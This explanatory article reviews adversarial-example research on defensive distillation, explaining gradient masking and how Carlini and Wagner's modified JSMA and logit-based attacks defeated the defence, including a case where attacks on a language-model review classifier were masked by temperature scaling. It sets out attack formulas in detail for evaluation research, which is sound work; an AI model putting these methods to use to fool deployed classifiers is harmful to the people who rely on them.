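# Defensive distillation and bounded ReLU: did they make neural networks more robust?

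## Adversarial examples and the ways robustness is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They found that changes too faint for a person to notice could make an image network label unrelated photographs "ostrich". The larger the change needed to cause a wrong answer, the more robust the network is.

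Researchers soon proposed defences. Defensive distillation (2015) trains a second network on the softened outputs of a first, and bounded ReLU (2017) caps the output of every neuron. *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) reported that distillation cut an attack's success rate from 95.89% to 0.45% on images of handwritten digits. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) presented attacks that succeeded against distilled networks on every image tried. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proposed CLEVER, a robustness score that requires no attack. By that score, both defences had made networks more robust.

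These results date from 2015 to 2018, but the weakness has persisted, as the title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) shows. The three findings are hard to reconcile without knowing what each number measures.

### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier is a function whose input x is a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one per pixel for a grey image and three per pixel for a colour one. Layers of artificial neurons turn that list into one raw score, called a logit, for each class. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through an activation function, most often the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which returns zero for a negative input and leaves a positive one unchanged.

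A final step, the softmax, converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 and serve as probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, write it with an extra constant T, the temperature:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here z_i is the logit of class i and q_i is its probability. The temperature T is normally 1. Take three classes with logits 4, 2 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 (rounded), and at T = 10 they are 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even, but dividing every logit by T doesn't change their order, so the classifier's answer stays the same.

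Attacks rely mostly on the gradient with respect to the input, which has one number per pixel giving the rate at which some output changes as that pixel gets brighter. This output is often the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. For these classifiers, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the image, instead of adjusting the weights as in training.

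Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that tiny adjustments can be enough because their effects add up. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, with every weight of size 0.05. Moving each pixel by 0.1, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the score by 784 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 3.92, which would overturn the lead of 2 in the example above. If the direction of each change is random, the effects mostly cancel, and the typical total is about 0.14. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that ReLU networks behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. The experiments of Szegedy and colleagues are consistent with this explanation. Their networks still correctly labelled about half of the digits under random noise with a standard deviation of 1, which made the digits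 hardly readable to a person, while adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

Most of the evidence on the two defences comes from two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels (784 in all), and 60,000 of the images are for training. CIFAR-10 contains colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats and trucks.

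### What counts as a small change, and who makes it

"Slightly" needs a number, and there are three customary ways to supply one. The L0 norm of a change counts the pixels that differ. The L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. They can disagree badly about which of two changes is the smaller, as a few alterations to an MNIST digit show:

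| Change | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel goes from black to white | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Two pixels change, by 0.3 and by 0.4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Every pixel changes by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |

The last change is the smallest of the three under L-infinity but the largest under L0 and L2. Carlini and Wagner note that none of these norms matches human perception perfectly. A defence can do well under one norm and badly under another, so a claim of robustness holds only for the norm used to measure it.

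Claims about robustness also depend on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if it changes the network's answer to any other class, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class, which is harder. Some target classes are also much harder to reach than others. On undefended MNIST networks, one version of the Carlini-Wagner attack needed a mean L2 change of 1.94 for the easiest target class and 6.03 for the hardest, so distortions from targeted and untargeted attacks are not directly comparable.

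Robustness tests also differ in how much the attacker knows. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) ranked attackers from those who have the trained network and its training data down to those who have only some recorded pairs of inputs and outputs. Akhtar and Mian (2018) define the common terms in the glossary of *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*. A white-box attack assumes complete knowledge of the network, including its weights, while a black-box attack is made without knowing the weights. An adaptive attack goes beyond white-box access because its designer studies the defence and builds the attack specifically to defeat it.

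The most important black-box method here is the transfer attack, in which the attacker makes adversarial examples on one network and uses them against another. Szegedy and colleagues tried this across six MNIST classifiers and found that between 2% and 87.1% of the examples transferred, depending on the pair. Even a rate in the middle of that range weakens the case for protecting a network by keeping its weights secret. Adversarial examples can also survive being printed and photographed. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) printed theirs on paper and photographed them with a phone, and a large fraction still fooled the classifier.

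### The attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues puts the addition argument to work in a single step. It computes the gradient of the loss J for the correct class y and moves every pixel by the same small amount ε in whichever direction raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y)\big)$$

On MNIST, a single gradient step with ε = 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits. The method takes little computation but is crude. Kurakin and colleagues refined it by taking many small steps, computing a new gradient after each, and clipping every pixel to keep it within ε of its original value. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, this iterated form caused more errors than the single step at small and moderate values of ε.

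"The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings", by Papernot and colleagues, introduced the Jacobian saliency map attack (JSMA), which aims for a low L0 norm, meaning that it changes few pixels. The attack computes the gradient of every class output with respect to every pixel, then ranks the pixels by how much changing them would raise the target class's output and lower the others. It changes the top-ranked pixels and repeats the process. On MNIST, it reached the target class 97.10% of the time and altered 4.02% of the pixels on average, or about 32 out of 784.

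DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) is an untargeted attack that looks for a small L2 change. For a linear classifier, the boundary between two classes is flat, and a textbook formula gives the shortest path to it. DeepFool replaces the network with its linear approximation at the current image, steps to the boundary of that approximation, and repeats from the new image until the predicted class changes.

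The Carlini-Wagner attack came last and was designed with defensive distillation in mind. It looks for the smallest change to an input that makes the network assign a chosen wrong class, and it has a separate version for each of the three norms.

### Minimum distortion and its bounds

All these attacks approach the same quantity from one side. For a given input and norm, the minimum distortion is the size of the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. With C(x) for that answer and r for the change,

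$$\Delta(x) = \min_r \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+r) \neq C(x)$$

Calling a defended network more robust means claiming that Δ increased, usually on average over a set of test images. Szegedy and colleagues described Δ as hard to compute exactly and used an approximation, and Weng and colleagues judged the formal verification methods of their day feasible only for very small networks. Researchers therefore rely on bounds or estimates of Δ.

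Suppose that for one picture of a 7 the minimum L2 distortion is 1.2, though nobody knows this.

```
0      0.4              1.2     1.5       2.0
|-------|----------------|-------|---------|------>  L2 size of change
        certified        minimum attack    attack
        lower bound      distort. B        A
```

Suppose the smallest change that makes a network misclassify an image has size 1.2, but the evaluators don't know this. Attack A finds a misclassified image at distance 2.0, so the minimum is at most 2.0. Attack B finds one at 1.5, which lowers the upper bound to 1.5. No successful attack can return a distance below 1.2, but a poor one can return a distance far above it, and an attack that finds nothing gives no bound. A proof that no change of size 0.4 or less alters the network's answer would give a certified lower bound, which holds against every attack, including those not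 yet invented. Together, these results would place the minimum between 0.4 and 1.5.

A CLEVER score is neither an upper bound found by an attack nor a proven lower bound. Weng and colleagues estimate a lower bound from gradients sampled around the image, and the estimate can be wrong. If the smallest perturbation that changes the classification had a size between 0.9 and 1.4, a score of 0.9 would be a correct but unproven lower bound, while a score of 1.4 would be too high. Nobody would notice the error if the smallest perturbation found by any attack was 1.5.

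Two upper bounds on the smallest change that fools a network can differ widely in practice. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured six undefended networks with both DeepFool and FGSM, and expressed each change as a fraction of the size of the image. For a small convolutional network on MNIST, DeepFool gave 0.2 and FGSM gave 1.0, so an evaluator using only FGSM would have credited the network with five times the robustness. Part of the gap comes from the set-up, which used a single ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. The ranking of two ImageNet networks also depended on the attack. GoogLeNet was more robust by FGSM (0.047 against 0.035 for CaffeNet), but CaffeNet was more robust by DeepFool (0.0027 against 0.0019 for GoogLeNet). A weak attack can therefore give the wrong answer about which of two networks is more robust, which is the comparison needed to evaluate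 a defence.

Many papers report a success rate instead of a distance, which is the share of images on which an attack finds an adversarial example, often within a fixed limit on how much the image can change. As with distance, this measure can prove that a network is weak but not that it is robust, because a low rate shows only that the attack used rarely worked.

### Gradient masking

An attack can fail even when adversarial examples are close by, because the network's gradients are useless to it. This is called gradient masking, and it can happen by design or by accident. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) explains that following the gradient from the original image does not lead an attacker towards the closest misclassified one. *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists the usual causes: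 gradients that do not exist or are incorrect, gradients that vary randomly between runs, and gradients too small or too large to compute with.

Very small gradients can make an attack fail without making the network more robust. Suppose a defence multiplies every logit by 100. No image changes its label, so the minimum distortion stays the same. But the logits 4, 2 and 0 from the earlier example become 400, 200 and 0, and the softmax gives the middle class a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, and the gradient of the loss becomes zero as well. FGSM then moves each pixel by ε times the sign of zero, which returns the original image, so its success rate collapses.

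Masking would not affect a transfer attack, because the attack takes its gradients from a different network. *Adversarially robust segmentation models learn perceptually-aligned gradients* (2022) describes this as the basic weakness of defences that work by masking, which do little to move the boundaries between classes. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) makes the same point about black-box attacks in general. The mistake persists, and the 2024 evaluation mentioned above found significant masking in a newly proposed defence.

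If the network in the diagram receives a defence, attack A, which used to find an adversarial example at 2.0, might now find none closer than 6.0. That result could mean that the minimum distortion has risen well above 1.2, or that it is still 1.2 and attack A has stopped working. Success rates are open to the same doubt, and so is CLEVER, which needs no attack but does need gradients. In their distillation paper, Papernot and colleagues reported that the defence had shrunk the gradients that attacks use by a factor of 10³⁰, and they offered this as the explanation of its success, but masking would produce the same shrinkage. Each figure reported in favour of distillation or bounded ReLU could therefore reflect either a rise in the minimum distortion or a failure of the measurement.

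## How defensive distillation works and what gains were reported

Defensive distillation adapts a method for shrinking networks. Hinton and colleagues wanted the accuracy of a large network with the computation of a small one, and they noticed that the probabilities a network gives to wrong classes carry information. One picture of a 2 may get a probability of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7, while another gets the two reversed. These probabilities show which other digit each 2 more closely resembles. An ordinary training label gives only the correct class, so it lacks this information.

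Such probabilities are too close to zero at T = 1 to influence training. Hinton and colleagues therefore raised the temperature of a large trained network until its outputs were suitably even, then trained a small network to reproduce those outputs at the same temperature. They then used the small network at T = 1. On the MNIST test set, their large network made 67 errors and a smaller network with ordinary training made 146. The smaller network made 74 errors when it was also trained to match the large network's outputs at T = 20.

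### The procedure

Papernot and colleagues kept this outline and changed its purpose. Their version has four steps:

1. Choose a temperature T above 1 and train a network, the teacher, on the training images and their correct labels, with the softmax at temperature T throughout.
2. Run the teacher on every training image, still at temperature T, and replace each image's label with the probabilities that come out. These are the soft labels. A badly written 7 might now have the label "0.6 for a 7, 0.4 for a 1", where the original label gave 1 to the 7 and 0 to everything else.
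3. Train another network of the same architecture, the distilled network, on the same images with the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the distilled network's temperature to 1 and put it to use. The teacher has no further role.

Unlike distillation for compression, defensive distillation saves no computation, because both networks have the same architecture. It also uses the high temperature earlier, training the teacher at T from the start. The defence requires one extra training run, and the finished network runs as fast as an undefended one. Papernot and colleagues wanted a defence that changed the architecture little, did not reduce accuracy and did not slow the network at test time. The method requires a softmax or a similar output to which a temperature can be applied.

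Papernot and colleagues wanted to make the network smoother, so that a small change to the input would change its outputs only a little. They reasoned that smaller gradients would force an attacker to make larger changes to the input.

### The theoretical case

They gave three arguments for expecting this result, and presented them as an initial step and not as a definitive case. One concerns the labels. For a single image X with label Y, training minimises the cross-entropy

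$$-\sum_i Y_i(X)\,\log F_i(X)$$

where F_i is the network's probability for class i. With an ordinary label, every term but one is zero, and only the probability of the correct class remains in the sum. Papernot and colleagues argued that this drives all the other outputs towards zero and makes the network overconfident, even about an 8 that shares some of its shapes with a 3. With soft labels every class keeps a term, so training pulls each output towards a target of its own.

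The paper also contains the main objection to this argument. If F is the teacher and F^d the distilled network, the cross-entropy between them splits into two parts:

$$H\big(F(X)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(F(X)\,\|\,F^d(X)\big)$$

The entropy H of the soft label does not depend on the distilled network. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL measures how far the distilled network's probabilities are from the teacher's, and it is zero only when the two agree. A perfectly trained distilled network would therefore match the teacher exactly. Papernot and colleagues acknowledged this but replied that real training is approximate and uses only finitely many examples, so in practice the distilled network differs from the teacher and resists attacks better.

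The argument fails even with that reply, because the teacher learned from ordinary labels. If those labels cause overconfidence, the teacher is overconfident, and a student that copies it accurately will be too. Any gain would have to come from errors in the copying or from the temperature.

The temperature is the subject of the argument about gradients. A network's Jacobian is the table of all its output gradients, with one entry for each pair of an output i and a pixel j. Differentiating the softmax at temperature T gives

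$$\frac{\partial F_i}{\partial X_j} = \frac{F_i}{T}\sum_{l} F_l\,\frac{\partial (z_i - z_l)}{\partial X_j}$$

where z_l is the logit of class l and F_l its probability at temperature T. Papernot and colleagues concluded that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature shrinks every entry, both because of the factor 1/T and because T also divides the logits behind the probabilities. The logits 4, 2 and 0 from the earlier example bear this out. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises the first logit at a rate of 1 and leaves the others alone. The entry for the first class then simplifies to q(1 − q)/T, where q is that class's probability, and it falls from 0.115 at T = 1 to 0.024 at T = 10 and 0.002 at T = 100.

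The conclusion doesn't hold for all logits, though. With logits of 40, 20 and 0, the first class has nearly all the probability at T = 1, and the entry is about 2 × 10⁻⁹. At T = 10 the entry is 0.012, millions of times larger. When one class dominates, the gradient increases or decreases with the temperature.

This matters because the last step of the defence lowers the temperature to 1. Papernot and colleagues expected the reset to be harmless, since it changes neither the weights nor the order of the classes. They suspected that training at a high temperature had built the lower sensitivity into the weights, but wrote that this needed further formal analysis. The formula also implies that if training at a high temperature leads to large logits, the reset will produce tiny gradients without moving any boundary between classes. Carlini and Wagner later found that this was happening.

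The remaining argument comes from learning theory. It uses a theorem of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, by which a learning rule generalises to new data if it satisfies two conditions. It must approach the lowest possible error on its training set as that set grows, and it must be stable. Stability means that for any two training sets S and S′ of size n that differ in a single example, and for any test example z,

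$$|\ell(A(S),z)-\ell(A(S'),z)| \le \varepsilon(n)$$

where A(S) is the network that the rule produces from S, ℓ is its loss, and ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows. Papernot and colleagues argued that at a suitable temperature the teacher produces nearly the same soft labels whichever single example changes, so that defensive distillation is stable. It also minimises the training error by design, and the theorem would then apply.

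They conceded that they had not strictly proved that a distilled network generalises better than an ordinary one, because training a deep network is not guaranteed to reach the optimum. Stability is also easy to achieve at a very high temperature, where every soft label approaches a uniform distribution, whatever the training set contained. Even a complete proof would not have established robustness to adversarial examples, because the theorem covers only new inputs from the same source as the training data, whereas an attacker picks inputs because the network gets them wrong. They also noted that adversarial examples need not come from the distribution that the network learns.

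### The attack experiments

The case for the defence therefore rested on experiments. Papernot and colleagues built one network for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, each with nine layers: four convolutional, two pooling, two fully connected and the softmax. They trained each architecture without distillation and then with distillation at temperatures from 1 to 100.

They used the JSMA attack, which chooses pixels in pairs. Papernot and colleagues explained why when they introduced it. In their example, one pixel raises the target output at a rate of 5 and the other outputs by 0.1, while a second pixel lowers the target by 0.5 and the others by 6. Neither pixel alone both raises the target and lowers the others, but together they raise the target by 4.5 and lower the others by 5.9. The attack sets the chosen pixels to a fixed high value and moves on to the next pair.

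An attempt failed once the attack had altered 112 features (individual numbers in the input). This limit reflects what people notice. In the study that introduced JSMA, 184 online participants correctly identified about 90% of altered digits when the attack had changed no more than 14.29% of the pixels (112 of 784), and 71% when it had changed more.

The layer from which the JSMA took its derivatives later proved important. The original attack used the logits, because the softmax produced extreme derivative values that made the choice of pixels less reliable. Papernot and colleagues told Carlini and Wagner that they instead used the output of the softmax, where the temperature acts, for the distillation experiments, according to *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016).

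For each network, the researchers drew 100 test images at random and tried to turn each one into all nine wrong classes, which makes 900 attempts. The share that succeeded depended strongly on the temperature:

| Attack success (%) | No distillation | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 5 | T = 10 | T = 20 | T = 30 | T = 40 | T = 50 | T = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.89 | 91 | 82.23 | 24.67 | 6.78 | 1.34 | 1.44 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 0.45 |
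| CIFAR-10 | 87.89 | 92.78 | 87.67 | 67 | 47.56 | 18.23 | 13.23 | 9.34 | 6.23 | 5.11 |

On MNIST, the number of successful attacks fell from 863 to 4. The variation from T = 20 onwards amounts to nine attempts and means little. For CIFAR-10, the paper's text gives 89.9% without distillation and 16.76% at T = 20, which differ slightly from the figures in its table but not enough to affect the result.

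The result at T = 1 shows the effect of soft labels without any rise in temperature. They helped very little on MNIST, and on CIFAR-10 the attack succeeded more often than it had without distillation. The test is imperfect, because an MNIST network is so confident at T = 1 that its soft labels are hardly soft. Still, nearly all of the benefit appeared only when the temperature was raised. Papernot and colleagues did not report the obvious comparison, a network trained once at a high temperature on ordinary labels and then reset to T = 1, so their results can't show whether the distilled network contributed anything that its teacher lacked.

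The MNIST rates level off at around T = 20 to 40, and the CIFAR-10 rates fall more slowly after that. Papernot and colleagues suggested that the probabilities are almost even by then, so a higher temperature can't soften them much further. The CIFAR-10 network's highest class probability, which can't be below 0.1 with ten classes, averaged 0.72 at T = 1, 0.14 at T = 20 and 0.11 at T = 40.

Defensive distillation had little effect on accuracy. At T = 20, the MNIST network's accuracy fell from 99.51% to 99.05%, while the CIFAR-10 network's rose from 80.95% to 81.39%. Neither network lost more than 1.37 percentage points at any temperature. On MNIST, the drop at T = 20 still almost doubled the number of mistakes, from 49 to 95 in 10,000. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the MNIST network and got similar accuracy, 99.4% without distillation and 99.1% with it.

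### Gradients, confidence and altered pixels

To test whether distillation had smoothed the network, Papernot and colleagues sorted the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images by the mean size of the gradients that an attacker would use:

| Mean gradient size | Images, no distillation | Images, distillation at T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.001 | 4,763 | 172 |
| Below 10⁻⁴⁰ | 8 | 7,908 |

This shift is the source of the claim that distillation reduced gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. That factor describes most images, but the average over all images can't have fallen nearly that much, because 172 of them still had gradients above 0.001.

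Gradients this small are an odd sign of smoothness. The networks ran in 32-bit arithmetic, which loses precision below about 10⁻³⁸ and has no positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so most of the distilled network's gradients were close to being rounded to zero. Yet the network could still tell cats from trucks, so its outputs had to change somewhere on the straight line from a picture of a cat to a picture of a truck, and the gradient had to be large there. Tiny gradients at the test images show that the outputs are flat at those points. They don't show how far away the steep part is, and the minimum distortion depends on that distance.

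Papernot and colleagues also measured the CIFAR-10 network's confidence, the probability it gave to its answer, with wrong answers scored as zero. The average rose from 71.85% for distillation at T = 1 to 81.06% at T = 20. This average cannot exceed the network's accuracy, which was 81.39% at T = 20, so the network's average confidence on the images it classified correctly was 99.6%. The paper counts the increase in confidence as an improvement, which fits badly with the argument for soft labels as a remedy for overconfidence.

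The reset to T = 1 could explain the contrast. If the top class has a probability of 0.14 at T = 20 and the other nine classes have equal logits, the top logit is about 7.6 higher than the rest. At T = 1, the same gap gives the top class a probability of more than 0.99.

Papernot and colleagues measured robustness directly by the number of features that JSMA had to alter. For each of the 10,000 test images, they took the smallest number over the nine target classes and expressed it as a share of all features. They then averaged these shares across the images to estimate the mean minimum L0 distortion. On MNIST, the average rose from 1.55% to 13.79% at T = 20, or from about 12 pixels to 108. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.39% to 2.56% at T = 50. They reported these increases as gains of 790% and 556%.

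The MNIST figure of 13.79% is close to the attack's limit of 112 pixels, or 14.3%. Papernot and colleagues don't explain how they counted images on which every attempt failed. In the paper that introduced JSMA, one of the two averages they reported counted each failed attempt as having the maximum distortion. If they did the same here, the 13.79% mostly reflects failed attempts.

This is an inference, but the numbers are consistent with it. At T = 20, only about 12 of the 900 attempts on MNIST succeeded, so at least 88 of the 100 images resisted all nine targets. If the whole test set were similar and each such image counted as 112 pixels, these images would contribute about 12.6 of the 13.79 percentage points. An average made up mostly of failures is a poor measure of the network's robustness. On CIFAR-10, the same limit is 3.6% of the 3,072 features, and the reported 2.56% is further below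 it, so failures may account for less of that figure.

### A second attack, and an attacker who knows the defence

All of these results came from one attack and one norm. The 2015 paper acknowledged that the defence might still be vulnerable to other attacks, including FGSM, but suggested that it would probably help against them too. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) tested FGSM on the same nine-layer MNIST design in a short note that July, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*. With ε = 0.3, a large change to every pixel, the attack fooled the undistilled network on 88.03% of the 10,000 test images. The rate fell as the distillation temperature rose, and at T = 100 it was below 1.5%.

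The note extended the evidence from the L0 norm to the L-infinity norm, but the second attack added less independent support than it might seem to. FGSM's loss gradient and JSMA's derivatives both pass through the same softmax. If the softmax had flattened the outputs around the test images, both attacks would fail for the same reason.

A transfer attack would not have needed the distilled network's gradients. The 2015 paper mentions transfer to justify its assumption that an attacker has access to the network, but neither the paper nor the note reports testing a distilled network on adversarial examples made for an undefended one.

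Papernot and colleagues also did not test an adaptive attack. They argued that defensive distillation would not start an arms race, because the existing attacks were designed to be approximately optimal against any network. They wrote of an attacker who knew about the defence that "it is not clear how he could exploit this".

The premise overestimated the attacks. JSMA is a greedy search that never revisits a pixel it has changed, and FGSM takes a single step. Neither is guaranteed to find a nearby adversarial example when one exists. In July 2016, Carlini and Wagner reported that a slightly modified JSMA reached its target in 96.4% of cases on an MNIST network distilled at T = 100. In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) accepted that newer attacks could evade the original defence.

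## Why attacks failed on distilled networks and how corrected attacks succeeded

Defensive distillation stopped the early attacks by making the network's logits very large. During training, the softmax divides every logit by the temperature T, but the loss still favours a probability close to 1 for the correct class. The network needs logits about 100 times as large at T = 100 as at T = 1 to reach that probability. After training, the defence sets the temperature back to 1, which removes the division but leaves the logits large.

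Carlini and Wagner measured the growth in logits on MNIST in July 2016. The absolute values of the ten logits added up to 5.8 on average in an undistilled network and to 482, 83 times as much, in one distilled at T = 100. The factor isn't always so close to T. In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019), Katzir and Elovici trained a network to tell two digits apart and found logits only about 15 times larger at T = 30.

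### What large logits do to the gradient

Two classes are enough to show the effect. Let d be the gap between the logit of the predicted class and the logit of the other class. At T = 1, the probability p of the predicted class and its gradient for pixel j are

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}, \qquad \frac{\partial p}{\partial x_j} = p(1-p)\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial x_j}$$

The factor p(1 − p) comes from the softmax. Suppose that a network trained at T = 1 has a gap of 5 for some image, and that training at a higher temperature multiplies the gap by T:

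| Training temperature | Gap d | Softmax factor p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.0066 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 20 | 100 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 40 | 200 | 10⁻⁸⁷ |

At T = 40 the gradient of the gap is 40 times larger, but this is negligible beside a factor of 10⁻⁸⁷. That factor rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the computed gradient is zero for every pixel and an attack that relies on it has no direction to follow.

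Standard software starts to lose the gradient of the loss well before the correct class leads by 200. In *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen (2026) show that once the lead d exceeds about 16.6, adding e⁻ᵈ to 1 gives exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, and the gradient for the correct class's logit becomes zero. The gradients for the other logits last until a lead of about 88. Between these two leads, an attack can still raise the wrong classes' logits, but it has no gradient for lowering the correct one. Their corrected formula keeps every gradient accurate up to a lead of about 88, so even software that used it would return zero at 200.

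If the gap of 5 grew in proportion to the temperature, it would pass these two thresholds at about T = 3.3 and T = 18. The JSMA's original success rate on MNIST fell over roughly that range, from 82% at T = 2 to 1.3% at T = 20. The match is only suggestive, because the gap varies widely between images.

### Why scaling leaves the minimum distortion unchanged

Multiplying every logit by the same positive constant, as in the earlier example with 100, does not change the network's predictions, so the minimum distortion stays the same.

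*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested this argument on a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers divided the model's logits by a very small temperature at test time. This changed no labels, so accuracy on unaltered reviews stayed at 88.96%. Accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words, rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, entirely because the attack failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. Accuracy also rose slightly, from 31.4% to 37.7%, under an attack that uses only the model's inputs and predictions. An attack that compares probabilities gets little information when nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1. Most of the apparent robustness disappeared when Raina and colleagues recalibrated the temperature.

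However, distilled and undistilled networks are trained separately on different labels, so one is not an exact multiple of the other, and their decision boundaries could differ. The scaling argument shows that large logits alone can defeat an attack, but only a better attack can show whether distillation also moved the boundaries.

### Repairing the JSMA

The first such attack was a modified JSMA. For each pair of pixels, the original JSMA computes how fast the target class's output rises as the pair changes (α) and how fast the combined output of all other classes changes (β). It then picks the pair with the largest −αβ among those with α above zero and β below zero.

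Papernot and colleagues calculated these rates from the softmax outputs when they tested distillation. When the softmax is saturated, α rounds to zero for every pair, so no pair qualifies and the attack stops.

The JSMA as first published used the logits, whose gradients don't vanish, but it fails on distilled networks too. Carlini and Wagner explained that it treats all logit changes as equally important, while the softmax doesn't. If the lowest logit rises from −100 to −90, that class's probability stays practically zero, but if the highest falls from 10 to 0, the predicted class can change. Changing a pixel might raise the target's logit by 10 and that of a class with near-zero probability by 15. This would help the attacker, but the JSMA rejects the change because the other classes' logits rise in total. Carlini and Wagner argued that distillation magnifies this flaw by enlarging the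 logits.

That last step is incomplete. Multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies α and β by 100, so their signs and the ranking of pixel pairs stay the same. A logit-based JSMA would therefore choose the same pixels on the scaled network. If it fails on a distilled network, the logits must also differ in some way other than size.

The modified attack made three changes:

- **It uses the softmax outputs.** A class with almost no probability then has almost no influence on the choice of pixel.
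- **It divides the logits by T before the softmax.** This undoes the enlargement, so the gradients no longer vanish.
- **It scores single pixels by α − β.** The original searched over pairs and used the product.

With F̂ for the rescaled softmax outputs and t for the target class, the attack picks the pixel

$$p^* = \arg\max_p \left( 2\,\frac{\partial \hat F_t}{\partial x_p} - \sum_j \frac{\partial \hat F_j}{\partial x_p} \right)$$

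Probabilities always add up to 1, so the sum on the right is zero, and the formula picks the pixel that raises the target's probability fastest. Pairs also became unnecessary, because any pixel that raises the target's probability must lower the combined probability of the other classes by the same amount, whereas few single pixels raise the target's logit while lowering the combined logits of the others. The third change therefore mainly made the attack faster, by a factor of 768 according to Carlini and Wagner, who reported only slightly better success from the new score.

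Rescaling requires the attacker to know T or to guess it from the size of the logits. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, describe dividing the logits by the gap between the two largest instead of by T.

The modified JSMA succeeded in 96.4% of attempts on the MNIST network distilled at T = 100, changing 36.4 pixels on average, or 4.7% of the image by Carlini and Wagner's count. They confirmed it also worked at other temperatures between 1 and 100. On an undistilled network, the same attack succeeded in only 86% of attempts and changed 45 pixels on average. They cautioned that this comparison was not entirely fair, because they had tuned the attack against distilled networks.

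### An attack based on the logits

The modified JSMA was still a greedy search, and it covered only the L0 norm. In August 2016, Carlini and Wagner presented attacks for all three norms. They started from the definition of a targeted adversarial example:

$$\min_\delta \; D(x, x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta)=t, \;\; x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Here δ is the change to the image, D is the distance in the chosen norm, C is the classifier's answer and t is the target class. Gradient methods cannot handle the condition C(x + δ) = t directly, because the answer jumps from one class to another. The attack therefore uses a function f that is zero or negative exactly when the classifier answers t, and adds it to the distance with a weight c:

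$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_p + c\, f(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

Carlini and Wagner compared seven candidates for f on MNIST and found that the best one used the logits Z. The version in the finished attack is

$$f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The difference inside the maximum is the lead that the strongest other class has over the target. It shrinks as the target's score catches up and becomes negative once the classifier outputs t. With κ = 0, increasing the target's lead beyond that point does not improve the objective. A positive κ makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ.

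The choice of f mattered even on undistilled networks. Along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example, the target's logit changes almost linearly, while its probability stays near zero for most of the way and then rises steeply. If f depends on the probability, c has to be enormous for the search to leave the original image, but the same c is far too large near the boundary, where the distance term then has little influence. One such f needed an average c of about a million. With randomly chosen targets, the attack found adversarial examples for 55% of the images using that f and for all of them using the logit version.

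On a distilled network, the logit version also avoids the problem of exponentials rounding to zero, because it contains none. If the logits are 83 times larger, f is too, and dividing c by 83 restores the balance.

Two details remain. Every pixel must stay between 0 and 1, and simply clipping it can leave it stuck at a limit, where its derivative is zero. The attack avoids this by writing each pixel in terms of a new variable w:

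$$x_i + \delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(w_i)+1\big)$$

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so any value of w gives a valid pixel, and the search can run over w without limits.

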